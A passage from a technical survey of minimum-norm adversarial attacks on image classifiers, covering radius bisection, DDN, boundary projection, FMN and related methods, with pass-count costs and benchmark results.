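The results resemble ALMA's, with the Carlini–Wagner attack about 4% to 6% behind on CIFAR-10 and far behind on the MNIST network trained against l∞ attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Carlini–Wagner attack took 15,230 seconds and the primal-dual attack with 10 restarts took 1,157. This factor of 13 roughly matches the factor of 16 in passes.

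These experiments don't isolate the effect of updating the weight during the run. Matyasko and Chau chose the best of three learning rates for their own attack on each network, but they list only one learning rate and starting weight for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their attack also had several random starting points on most datasets, while the Carlini–Wagner attack apparently had one. The closest to an equal comparison is the set of Restricted ImageNet runs with a single restart. In those runs, the primal-dual attack found shorter perturbations on all three networks with about a ninth as many passes, although the Carlini–Wagner attack ran only 1,000 iterations per round.

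## Searching for the smallest radius with repeated attacks

A radius is easier to guess than a penalty weight because it is a distance in the same unit as the answer. A minimum-norm attack can search over radii by repeatedly running a fixed-radius attack, reducing the radius after a success and raising it after a failure. This works with any fixed-radius attack. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to 41 attack implementations to find small perturbations that carry over from one network to another.

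### Bisection and what it costs

A perfect attack would fail at every radius below the smallest distance $d^*$ and succeed at every radius above it, and bisection finds the point where failure turns into success:

1. Run the attack at a starting radius. If it fails, double the radius until it succeeds.
2. Take the smallest successful radius as the upper bound and the largest failed radius (or 0) as the lower bound.
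3. Run the attack halfway between the bounds. A success lowers the upper bound to that radius, and a failure raises the lower bound to it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the interval is narrow enough, then return the closest adversarial example from any run.

Let $K$ be the number of iterations per run, $n_{\text{open}}$ the number of runs in the opening phase, $w$ the width of the interval after that phase and $r$ the resolution wanted. Each iteration takes a forward and a backward pass, so

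$$\text{passes} = 2K\,\big(n_{\text{open}} + n_{\text{halvings}}\big), \qquad n_{\text{halvings}} = \Big\lceil \log_2 \frac{w}{r} \Big\rceil$$

Halving the interval from 0 to 2 ten times leaves an interval $2/1024$, or about 0.002, wide. With a 100-step attack, this search takes 2,000 passes, compared with 200 for one radius. Checking first that the attack succeeds at radius 2 adds at most another 200. Ten runs at evenly spaced radii would also take 2,000 passes but would locate the smallest distance only to within 0.2.

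The table shows this search on a made-up image whose nearest adversarial example is 0.7 away. The iteration counts in the last column are also made up, and assume that each run stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Run | Radius | Result | Interval left | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | succeeds | 0 to 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.500 | fails | 0.5 to 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.750 | succeeds | 0.5 to 0.75 | 20 |
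| 4 | 0.625 | fails | 0.625 to 0.75 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.688 | fails | 0.688 to 0.75 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.719 | succeeds | 0.688 to 0.719 | 45 |
| 7 | 0.703 | succeeds | 0.688 to 0.703 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.695 | fails | 0.695 to 0.703 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.699 | fails | 0.699 to 0.703 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.701 | succeeds | 0.699 to 0.701 | 90 |

### The search in AttackBench

To compare fixed-radius attacks with minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues give each fixed-radius attack ten search steps within a total limit of 2,000 passes. This leaves 100 iterations per run for an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The l2 search starts at radius 1, doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until it has both a failure and a success, and then bisects with the remaining runs. For other norms, only the starting radius changes, to 100 for l0, 10 for l1 and 1/255 for l∞.

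The final resolution depends on how far away the adversarial example is:

| Smallest successful radius | Opening runs | Interval after opening | Halvings left | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 6 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 8 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 0.063 |

For distances below 1, the opening phase wastes no attacks, because halving the radius after each success is the same as bisecting the interval from 0 to 1. For larger distances, the final interval is wider, but still at most about 1% of the distance.

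Some attacks don't use the whole limit of 2,000 passes per image. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD in this search took 775 forward and 755 backward passes, about three-quarters of the limit. On ImageNet, the version with the highest score took 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes.

### Why failed radii cost more

A fixed-radius attack can stop at its first misclassified image, because one is enough to lower the search's upper bound. *σ-zero* (2024), which introduces a minimum-norm attack for the l0 norm, describes fixed-radius attacks as stopping this way. A failed run can't stop early, because the next iteration might succeed. In the invented search, the five failures take 500 iterations in total and the five successes take 235. At two passes per iteration, that is 1,470 passes instead of 2,000. Successful runs also get longer as the radius approaches 0.7, because fewer perturbations within the ball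 cause a misclassification.

Restarts and targeted runs widen the gap. With nine targeted runs of 100 steps, a failed radius takes 1,800 passes, because the attack has to try every target. A successful radius takes 200 or fewer if the first target works. Ten radii, half of them failures, would then take about 10,000 passes.

Measured pass counts are of the same order. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports that bisecting the radius separately for each image with targeted Auto-PGD, to a precision of 0.01, took about 10,700 passes per image on CIFAR-10, 12,200 on ImageNet and 24,500 on MNIST. Each figure is an average over several networks.

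The best radius to try next also depends on how many passes failed and successful runs take. For a search along a line, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that testing the midpoint minimises the expected number of tests if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. When a failed run takes nine times as many passes as a successful one, as in the targeted example, testing a radius about 82% of the way up the interval minimises the expected number of passes. The search then needs about 15 runs instead of ten to reach the same resolution, but fewer than three of them fail, and the expected total falls from 10,000 passes to about 7,200.

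### Separate radii and warm starts

A graphics card processes many images at once, but after a few runs each image needs its own radius. If the code accepts only one radius per batch, the search has to split the batch into smaller and smaller groups. The number of passes per image stays the same, but the card processes fewer images at once.

Cinà and colleagues found that only one of the six libraries they tested, AdvLib, lets a fixed-radius attack use a separate radius for each image. This may help explain their timings for l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. AdvLib's PGD took 282 seconds and Foolbox's nearly identical basic iterative method took 692, although each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. Other differences in the code could account for part of the gap.

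A warm start saves iterations by reusing the previous run's result. If the last run returned a perturbation $\delta$ and the next radius is $\varepsilon'$, the new run starts from

$$\delta_0 = \frac{\varepsilon'}{\|\delta\|_2}\,\delta$$

This changes the perturbation's length but keeps its direction. It also works after a failed attack, because a perturbation that doesn't change the label has usually still lowered the margin.

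*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses a related idea to strengthen an l1 attack at a single radius $\varepsilon$. The attack spends 30% of its iterations at radius $3\varepsilon$, 30% at $2\varepsilon$ and 40% at $\varepsilon$, and projects each result onto the next, smaller ball. The best points for an l1 attack tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the ball, which are hard to reach directly but lie inside any larger ball. The l2 ball has no such faces, so a warm start there mainly saves iterations.

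A warm start helps only if the first steps are short enough to preserve it. Auto-PGD begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$. If that step is perpendicular to the starting perturbation, the projected perturbation points 63 degrees away from the starting one. Warm starts also make runs less independent, so if the first run settles in a poor direction, later runs may stay there.

### When a failed run misleads the search

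A successful run always gives a valid upper bound, but a failed run may have missed an adversarial example within its radius. The search then raises its lower bound past the true minimum and never lowers it again.

Suppose the first run in the hypothetical search, at radius 1, wrongly fails. The search then looks only between 1 and 2. Even if all nine remaining runs succeed, it returns a radius of about 1.002 instead of 0.7. The narrow final interval makes this result look precise, but more halvings would only bring it closer to 1.

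Nine successes in a row after an early failure suggest that the attack may have missed an adversarial example at the failed radius. If the smallest distance were equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, only one search in 512 would end this way. A search that ends just above an early failure should therefore rerun the attack at the failed radius, with more iterations or another starting point.

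False failures are most likely at radii just above the smallest distance, where few perturbations work, but they do little harm there. They do more harm at radii far above it, and this must have happened for two of the networks tested in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. The table compares median l2 distances from the bisection with those from ALMA, the attack that adjusts its penalty weight at every step.

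| Network | Bisection with targeted Auto-PGD | Passes | ALMA, 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.31 | 26,144 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained against l2 attacks | 2.58 | 26,800 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 3.36 | 27,818 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 3.57 | 18,559 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.09 | 8,648 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.68 | 11,342 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 0.91 | 12,372 | 0.92 |

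On five of the seven networks, the two methods agree to within 0.01. On the TRADES and CROWN-IBP networks, the bisection's median perturbation is 2.2 and 2.8 times as long, despite nine to 14 times as many passes. The bisection's precision was 0.01, which is too fine to explain a gap of about 2, so the attack must have failed at radii where adversarial examples existed. The Carlini–Wagner attack also did worst on these two networks, which suggests that their gradients are hard to follow.

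A badly chosen step size can also cause false failures. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) bisects over l2 radii from 0 to 5, using runs of 50 steps with a basic step of 0.01. Fixed steps of that size would add up to only 0.5, far short of a radius of 5, but the paper adapts the step to the radius. An older version of Foolbox has a built-in search that keeps the ratio of step size to radius constant (*Gradient-based attacks*, Foolbox documentation). Auto-PGD needs no adjustment because its first step is a multiple of the radius.

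Mistakes in updating the bounds have a similar effect. In Wu and colleagues' pseudocode, the search lowers the upper bound only if the new adversarial example is closer than the best so far, and otherwise raises the lower bound. Suppose a run at radius 1 returns an example at distance 0.6, and a run at 0.75 then returns one at 0.7. The second run succeeded, but the search treats it as a failure and moves up to the range from 0.75 to 1, where it is unlikely to find anything better than 0.6. It should instead take 0.6 as its upper bound after the first run. The problem doesn't arise if every perturbation uses the full radius.

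### Bisecting along a line

A fixed-radius attack usually ends well past the decision boundary, and much of the excess is cheap to remove. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the adversarial one, every point

$$x(s) = x + s\,(x'-x), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

is also a valid image, so the search needs no clipping. At $s=0$ the label is right and at $s=1$ it is wrong. Bisection over $s$ finds a point where the label changes, and each test takes one forward pass, because only the label matters. Ten tests narrow $s$ to an interval of about 0.001, for 5% of the passes in one 100-step run.

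This search is standard for attackers who can see only a model's predicted label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that it usually takes about 20 queries per direction for a precision of 0.001. To find only the better of two directions, the paper tests both at the same distance, which reduces the number to about 13 queries per comparison. If only one direction changes the label at that distance, it is the better one, and neither boundary point needs to be located exactly.

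An attacker who can see the logits needs even fewer passes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, finish their attack with three forward passes along the line. Let $h$ be the wrong class's logit minus the true class's, which is negative at $x$ and positive at $x'$. If $h$ changed at a constant rate, it would be zero at

$$x' - \frac{h(x')}{h(x')-h(x)}\,(x'-x)$$

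Suppose $h$ is −5 at the original image and 0.6 at an adversarial image 1.12 away. The formula moves the adversarial image $0.6/5.6$, or about 11%, of the way back to the original, to a distance of 1.0. Because real networks aren't exactly linear, the attack evaluates $h$ at the new point, uses that point to replace the endpoint where $h$ has the same sign, and repeats. The printed formula mistakenly adds $h(x)$ in the denominator instead of subtracting it, which in this example would move the point farther from the original.

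The line search can't change the perturbation's direction. If the boundary is locally flat, the point it finds is 6% too far away when the direction is 20 degrees from the best one, and 15% too far at 30 degrees. Its distance is still a valid upper bound on the minimum norm, so using the line search after every successful attack can save several runs in the search for the smallest radius.

### More radii or longer runs

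Under a fixed limit, every extra radius shortens all the runs. With 2,000 passes and a starting interval from 0 to 2, the choices include:

| Radii | Iterations per run | Final width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.000002 |

A width of 0.002 is less than the effect of changing one pixel value by a single step of 1/255, so going from ten radii to 20 has no useful benefit and, for the same total number of steps, halves the length of each run. Shorter runs are more likely to miss an adversarial example that exists. The l2 version of the basic iterative method in the older Foolbox uses even shorter runs, with 20 search steps of ten iterations each by default. It finds the smallest radius at which a ten-step attack succeeds to within a millionth, but that radius may be far from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness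 for Regression* uses five restarts of 50 steps at each radius. A tolerance of 0.001 on the interval from 0 to 5 needs 13 halvings, or about 6,500 passes. This number is multiplied by the number of noise samples because the attacked model is averaged over random noise.

Reducing the number of radii from ten to five is a more interesting choice, because the line search can supply the missing precision. Five runs of 195 iterations, each followed by ten forward passes along the line, fit within 2,000 passes. The runs then mainly find better directions, which longer runs do more reliably. On networks where 100 iterations already find nearly all the adversarial examples, the extra iterations add little, but on networks like TRADES and CROWN-IBP, a false failure hurts the result far more than a wide final interval.

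## Adjusting the radius inside a single run

An attack can adjust its radius at every step, much as ALMA adjusts its penalty weight. It shrinks the radius slightly when the network mislabels the current image and enlarges it slightly when the network still labels the image correctly. A single run then replaces the whole search.

### The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack

Rony and colleagues built the Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) on this idea. The gradient sets the direction of the perturbation, and the predicted label alone sets its length. DDN needs no penalty weight because it never adds the length to the loss.

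The attack starts from the original image with a radius of 1. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run the network forwards on the current image to get its label and cross-entropy, and backwards to get the gradient. In a targeted attack, the loss is the target's cross-entropy and the gradient changes sign, so that the step lowers the loss.
2. Divide the gradient by its length and multiply it by the step size $\alpha$, which falls from 1 to 0.01 by cosine annealing.
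3. Add the result to the perturbation.
4. If the network mislabelled the current image, multiply the radius by $1-\gamma$. Otherwise, multiply it by $1+\gamma$. Rony and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.05$.
5. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the new radius.
6. Clip every pixel value to the range 0 to 1 and round it to the nearest of the 256 levels in an image file.

At the end, the attack returns the closest misclassified image out of all those it visited. With $\varepsilon_k$ for the radius and $\delta_k$ for the perturbation after step 3, the new image before clipping is

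$$x_k = x + \varepsilon_k \frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the network mislabels } x_{k-1} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DDN shortens a perturbation that is too long and lengthens one that is too short, so every image lies exactly on the sphere before clipping and rounding. The projection in PGD only shortens perturbations that are too long.

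The published listing carries the unscaled $\delta_k$ into the next step, while the text and the diagram start each step from the rescaled image. The version in the text is almost certainly the intended one. If the listing were followed, the unscaled sum could grow to a length of about 50 in a run of 100 steps, and a late step of 0.01 would hardly change its direction.

### A flat boundary 0.6 away

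Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an l2 distance of 0.6 from the image. The gradient points straight at it from everywhere, so the direction is right from the first step and only the radius needs adjusting. The table leaves out clipping and rounding.

| Step | Distance before the step | Label there | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.050 | wrong | 0.998 |
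| 3 | 0.998 | wrong | 0.948 |
| … | … | wrong | … |
| 11 | 0.662 | wrong | 0.629 |
| 12 | 0.629 | wrong | 0.597 |
| 13 | 0.597 | right | 0.627 |
| 14 | 0.627 | wrong | 0.596 |
| 15 | 0.596 | right | 0.626 |

The first step raises the radius to 1.05 because the network labels the original image correctly. Eleven reductions then bring it to 0.597, just inside the boundary at 0.6, and it then moves back and forth across that value.

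The search is finer than its 5% step size because one increase followed by one decrease multiplies the radius by $(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$, or 0.9975. Each misclassified image is therefore 0.25% closer to the original than the one before. The distances fall from 0.629 at step 11 to 0.601 at step 47. The next increase doesn't quite reach the boundary, so the radius rises twice in a row and the slow decrease starts again from 0.629. By step 88, the best distance is 0.6002.

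On a real network, the perturbation's direction changes at the same time as its radius. Rony and colleagues point out that only the radius moves back and forth once the boundary is tangent to the sphere, because the gradient and the perturbation then point the same way and adding them no longer changes the direction.

### Why γ is about 0.05

The value of γ follows from the size of the smallest possible perturbation. An ordinary image file can change by no less than one pixel value by one level, a length of 1/255. Rounding to the nearest level turns any change below 1.5 levels into a change of one level at most, so the radius has to be able to fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.0059. If all $K$ steps shrink it, this requires

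$$\varepsilon_0 (1-\gamma)^K < \frac{1.5}{255} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma > 1 - \left(\frac{1.5}{255\,\varepsilon_0}\right)^{1/K}$$

With a starting radius of 1 and 100 steps, the right-hand side is 0.0501. The rounded value of 0.05 slightly violates the condition, since $0.95^{100}$ is 0.00592, but the difference is probably too small to notice.

A smaller γ would make the oscillation finer and the approach slower. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a 100-step run couldn't bring the radius below 0.37, but the average distance on an undefended CIFAR-10 network is about 0.15. Even with $\gamma = 0.05$, reaching 0.15 takes 38 reductions, so a 100-step run uses more than a third of its steps to bring the radius to roughly the right size. Longer runs could use a smaller γ, since the condition requires only 0.0051 for 1,000 steps, but Rony and colleagues kept 0.05 for every run.

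The starting radius and γ need to suit each other, and software defaults can mismatch them. Foolbox keeps the original defaults of radius 1, 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.05$. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn*, which wraps AdvLib's version of DDN, starts from a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03) and shrinks γ by cosine annealing. If γ starts at 0.05 and ends near zero, 100 steps can enlarge the radius about twelvefold, to at most about 0.37. The run would then fail on every image whose nearest adversarial example is farther away, and a defended network would look much more robust than it is. More steps or a larger starting radius would solve the problem.

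### Results with 100, 300 and 1,000 steps

Rony and colleagues tested untargeted DDN on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, using runs of about 200, 600 and 2,000 passes per image.

| Dataset | Steps | Success | Mean distance | Median distance | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 100% | 1.4563 | 1.4506 | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | 300 | 100% | 1.4357 | 1.4386 | 4.5 s |
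| MNIST | 1,000 | 100% | 1.4240 | 1.4342 | 14.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100% | 0.1503 | 0.1333 | 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 100% | 0.1487 | 0.1322 | 14.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1480 | 0.1317 | 47.6 s |
| ImageNet | 100 | 99.6% | 0.3831 | 0.3227 | 594 s |
| ImageNet | 300 | 100% | 0.3749 | 0.3210 | 1,779 s |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100% | 0.3617 | 0.3188 | 5,934 s |

DDN's 100-step run found perturbations 4% longer than those of the full Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, 3% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 18% shorter on ImageNet. It took just under ten minutes on the ImageNet images, while the full Carlini–Wagner attack took 35.5 hours. A single 100-step run of the Carlini–Wagner attack gave perturbations 9% longer than DDN's on MNIST, 15% longer on CIFAR-10 and more than twice as long on ImageNet, even though it was tuned separately for each dataset and DDN used the same settings for all three.

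Running DDN for ten times as many steps shortened its perturbations by only 1.5% on CIFAR-10, 2.2% on MNIST and 5.6% on ImageNet. Most of the gain on ImageNet came after step 300, so the longer run may be worthwhile there.

The ImageNet figures are more impressive than they look because pixel values are rounded to steps of 1/255. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, and a perturbation of length 0.36 can change at most about 8,500 of them, or 3%. Rony and colleagues mention rounding only for DDN.

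### Where Carlini–Wagner stayed closer

DDN isn't always the stronger attack. In the table, an attack that used hundreds of times as many passes sometimes reached a smaller mean distance than DDN.

| Test | Carlini–Wagner, full | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| MNIST, average target | 1.948 | 1.976 | 1.951 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 2.537 | 2.601 | 2.535 |
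| CIFAR-10, average target | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet, average target | 0.96 | 1.026 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet, hardest target | 2.22 | 1.707 | 1.224 |

On targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations 2% to 4% smaller than DDN's, even when DDN ran for 1,000 steps. On a larger undefended CIFAR-10 network, its untargeted perturbations were about 6% smaller (0.134 against 0.143). The ImageNet rows are a weaker comparison because their Carlini–Wagner distances come from the original 2016 paper rather than a rerun.

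The order reversed on defended networks. Rony and colleagues tested four, two for each of the smaller datasets, and 1,000 steps of DDN gave a smaller mean norm than Carlini–Wagner on all of them. The largest gap was on an MNIST network trained against l∞ attacks, where the mean was 1.84 for DDN and 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the images. DDN is therefore a good first choice for testing a defence, but the slower Carlini–Wagner attack is still useful on an undefended network when a 3% difference in norm matters.

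### Training on DDN's adversarial examples

In adversarial training, an attack generates new adversarial examples at every training step, and the network trains on them. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which took 72,000 passes per image on CIFAR-10, is far too slow for this. DDN with 100 steps takes 200 passes per image, which is slow but feasible.

The usual method of adversarial training, from Madry and colleagues, trains on the image with the highest loss inside a ball of fixed radius. Rony and colleagues instead train on the closest adversarial example that DDN finds, aiming to push the decision boundary away from each image. If that example lies beyond a maximum distance (2.4 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10), they pull it back to that distance. On CIFAR-10, they first trained normally for 200 epochs, then with DDN for the last 30.

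The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 67.6% accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 39.9% at radius 1, compared with 56.1% and 24.4% for the Madry network. It was also more accurate on clean images (89.0% versus 87.3%). The l2 comparison favors it, though, because a network trained against l2 perturbations should do better in an l2 test, and Pintor and colleagues describe the Madry networks as trained against l∞ attacks.

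These were leading results in 2018 and 2019, when the same methods took first place for untargeted attacks in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of defended networks, lists a 2023 model with 84.97% robust accuracy at the same radius. The DDN-trained network now has a measured robust accuracy of about 66%, because later attacks fooled it on more images.

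### Walking along the boundary instead of across it

DDN shortens a perturbation by scaling the whole vector, which often moves the image back across the decision boundary to the correct side. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Walking on the Edge* that this crossing back and forth wastes steps. Their attack, boundary projection, moves quickly to any misclassified image and then slides along the boundary towards the original.

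A two-pixel example shows the difference. Suppose the network mislabels every image whose first pixel has risen by more than 0.59, and the current perturbation is (0.60, 0.30), which has length 0.671. The gradient points along the first pixel. The 0.30 change to the second pixel does not help the attack, so the shortest successful perturbation is close to (0.59, 0).

Both attacks now reduce the target length by 5%, to 0.637. DDN adds a gradient step of, say, 0.05 and rescales (0.65, 0.30) to (0.579, 0.267). The first pixel has dropped below 0.59, so the image is classified correctly again and the radius must grow at the next step. Boundary projection keeps the component along the gradient at 0.60 and shortens only the other one, giving (0.60, 0.215). The image stays misclassified, and the wasted part of the perturbation has shrunk by more than a quarter.

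If the network still labels the perturbed image correctly, boundary projection sets a longer target length for the perturbation and moves along the gradient until it reaches it. The changes in length shrink steadily over the run, so the length stabilizes.

Zhang and colleagues report less distortion on ImageNet in 20 steps (40 passes) than DDN gets in 100 steps (200 passes), with rounded images in both cases. Their method relies on the boundary being nearly flat over the length of one move. If the boundary curved strongly, the move would carry the image back across it, as DDN's scaling does.

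### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, keeps DDN's update but replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin, so the gradient is less likely to vanish when the network is confident. FMN also allows perturbations shorter than the radius. This makes little difference in l2, but it lets the attack work with the l0, l1 and l∞ norms, where stretching every perturbation to the full radius hinders the search.

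The biggest change concerns the start of the run. FMN has no starting radius to choose. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the margin $m$ and its gradient at the current image:

$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_2 + \frac{m(x_{k-1})}{\|\nabla m(x_{k-1})\|_2}$$

If the true class leads by 3 logits and that lead shrinks by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary should be $3/5 = 0.6$ away. DDN needed twelve steps to get its radius there, and FMN needs one gradient, which it has to compute anyway. If the boundary were exactly straight, the rule as published would put the image on the boundary, where the two classes tie, and leave it there, because the estimated remaining distance would then be zero. The boundaries of real networks curve, so the estimate is a little too short or too long, and the attack corrects it at the next step.

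After the first success, the radius changes by a factor, as in DDN, but the factor shrinks:

$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} \min\big(\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\ \|\delta^*\|_2\big) & \text{if the network mislabels } x_{k-1} \\ \varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the shortest successful perturbation so far. Taking the minimum helps after a poor estimate. For example, if a flat margin produces a radius of 300 and the attack then succeeds at distance 1.2, the radius drops to 1.2 at once. The factor $\gamma_k$ falls by cosine annealing from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, so the radius oscillates widely at first and hardly at all by the end.

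The attack can also start from an image of another class. It then uses ten bisection steps along the line to the original to find a point near the boundary, and continues from there with the ordinary updates.

### How FMN compares with DDN

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on seven networks with up to 1,000 steps per run. They tuned the settings once for the whole dataset and also separately for each image, keeping the best of 10 to 16 runs. The table shows median l2 distances for untargeted attacks. IBP is a training method based on provable bounds.

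| Network | DDN, tuned per image | FMN, tuned per image | DDN, one setting | FMN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, trained against l∞ attacks | 1.71 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, trained with IBP | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
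| CIFAR-10, l∞ training with extra data | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With per-image tuning, FMN finds a smaller median perturbation than DDN on five networks. But FMN had twelve runs of 1,000 steps per image, while DDN had ten runs, five of them with 200 steps, so FMN used 24,000 passes per image and DDN used 12,000. With one setting for all images, which is how most people would run the attacks, each has the smaller median on three networks and they tie on one. Pintor and colleagues describe their l2 results as comparable to the state of the art and claim clear gains only in other norms.

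FMN's estimate of the boundary distance does not speed things up on easy networks either. On five of the seven networks, DDN came within 10% of its final distance after 4 to 20 steps, and FMN did so after 7 to 28. DDN's starting radius was one of the tuned settings, which removes much of the disadvantage that the estimate was meant to fix. FMN was faster on the two hard MNIST networks, taking 94 steps against DDN's 136 on the l∞-trained one and 190 against 474 on the IBP one. But its final distance on the IBP network was longer than DDN's, and Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hamper its first steps.

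On two undefended ImageNet networks at an l2 radius of 0.15, FMN fooled 65.8% and 66.2% of images, while PGD, a fixed-radius attack, fooled 61.7% and 61.4% with a tuned step size. Both ran for 1,000 steps, and FMN's run also gave the rest of the robustness curve. FMN also lowered the robust accuracy of the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network to 65.5%, below the best earlier figure of 66.4%, though on a sample of only 1,000 images.

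### Tuning FMN's loss, optimiser and schedule

FMN fixes its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule in advance. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the best combination for each network. It has twelve to choose from, built from three losses (cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR) and three optimisers (gradient descent with either of two schedules, Adam, and AdaMax, a variant of Adam).

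They also dropped the first-order estimate of the radius, because with a different loss it would need an extra backward pass at every step. In their preliminary tests, the estimate helped early in the run but hardly changed the final result, which agrees with the l2 speeds above.

For each combination, they tuned the remaining settings, such as the learning rate and momentum, with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings. Each of 32 trials ran a 200-step attack on 128 images and recorded the median distance. The first eight trials used settings spread evenly over the range, and the other 24 used settings picked with the model.

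One attack on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, while tuning one combination took 263 seconds. Tuning all twelve takes about 20 million passes. For 1,000 test images, that is nearly 20,000 passes per image, compared with 400 for a single 200-step run. The number of tuning passes doesn't depend on the size of the test set, so tuning matters much less with 10,000 images, but it must be repeated for every new network.

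Mura and colleagues ran all their experiments in the l∞ norm. On nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the best tuned version of FMN lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points compared with standard FMN. It beat the better of two Auto-PGD runs on seven of the nine, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. With 1,000 test images, 0.1 points is one image, and the comparison uses the best of three tuned versions of FMN, while Auto-PGD was not tuned in the same way. Not counting the search, the tuned attack took about 5 seconds on 128 images. Five rounds of bisection with Auto-PGD took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a slightly larger median perturbation.

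The best combination used the DLR loss on all nine CIFAR-10 networks. On six of them it also used gradient descent with cosine annealing, which makes it standard FMN with a different loss and tuned settings. The gain would probably be smaller in l2, because the three losses were within a point of one another on Croce and Hein's l2 networks. Mura and colleagues leave l2 to future work.

### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

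Until recently, Auto-PGD could give a minimum-norm result only through a search over repeated runs. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a version that adjusts the radius inside the run, which they call APGD<sub>min</sub>. It is close to FMN with Auto-PGD's steps:

- The first radius comes from the margin-over-gradient estimate.
- After a success, the radius shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation so far. After a failure, it grows. The rate of change falls by cosine annealing.
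- Whenever the radius changes, the step size changes by the same factor.
- At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and goes back to the closest adversarial example found.

Scaling the step size with the radius keeps the two schedules from interfering. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the radius, so a radius estimate of 0.6 gives a step of 1.2. If the radius then fell to 0.3 and the step stayed at 1.2, each step would be four times the radius and would discard most of the direction found so far. With scaling, the step stays at twice the radius until a checkpoint halves the step size.

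A minimum-norm attack also needs a different return point at each checkpoint. Ordinary Auto-PGD goes back to the image with the highest loss, which suits a search for the worst case inside a ball. But that image is likely to have one of the longest perturbations, and a minimum-norm attack is meant to find the shortest.

The evidence for the new attack in l2 is indirect. Scionis and colleagues built their combinations of l2 runs by repeatedly adding the run that most improved the combined result per pass. At every budget, the combination included APGD<sub>min</sub> with both the DLR and the cross-entropy loss. It never included DDN or FMN, although both were in the pool. An attack may be left out because it is weak or because the attacks already chosen find the same perturbations. For FMN, such overlap is at least as likely an explanation as weakness, since APGD<sub>min</sub> uses FMN's radius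 rule.

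## Stepping to a linear estimate of the decision boundary

Dividing the logit margin by the length of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. FMN uses this estimate only to set its first radii. Other attacks step straight to the estimated boundary, so they don't need a penalty weight or a search over radii.

### The distance to a flat boundary

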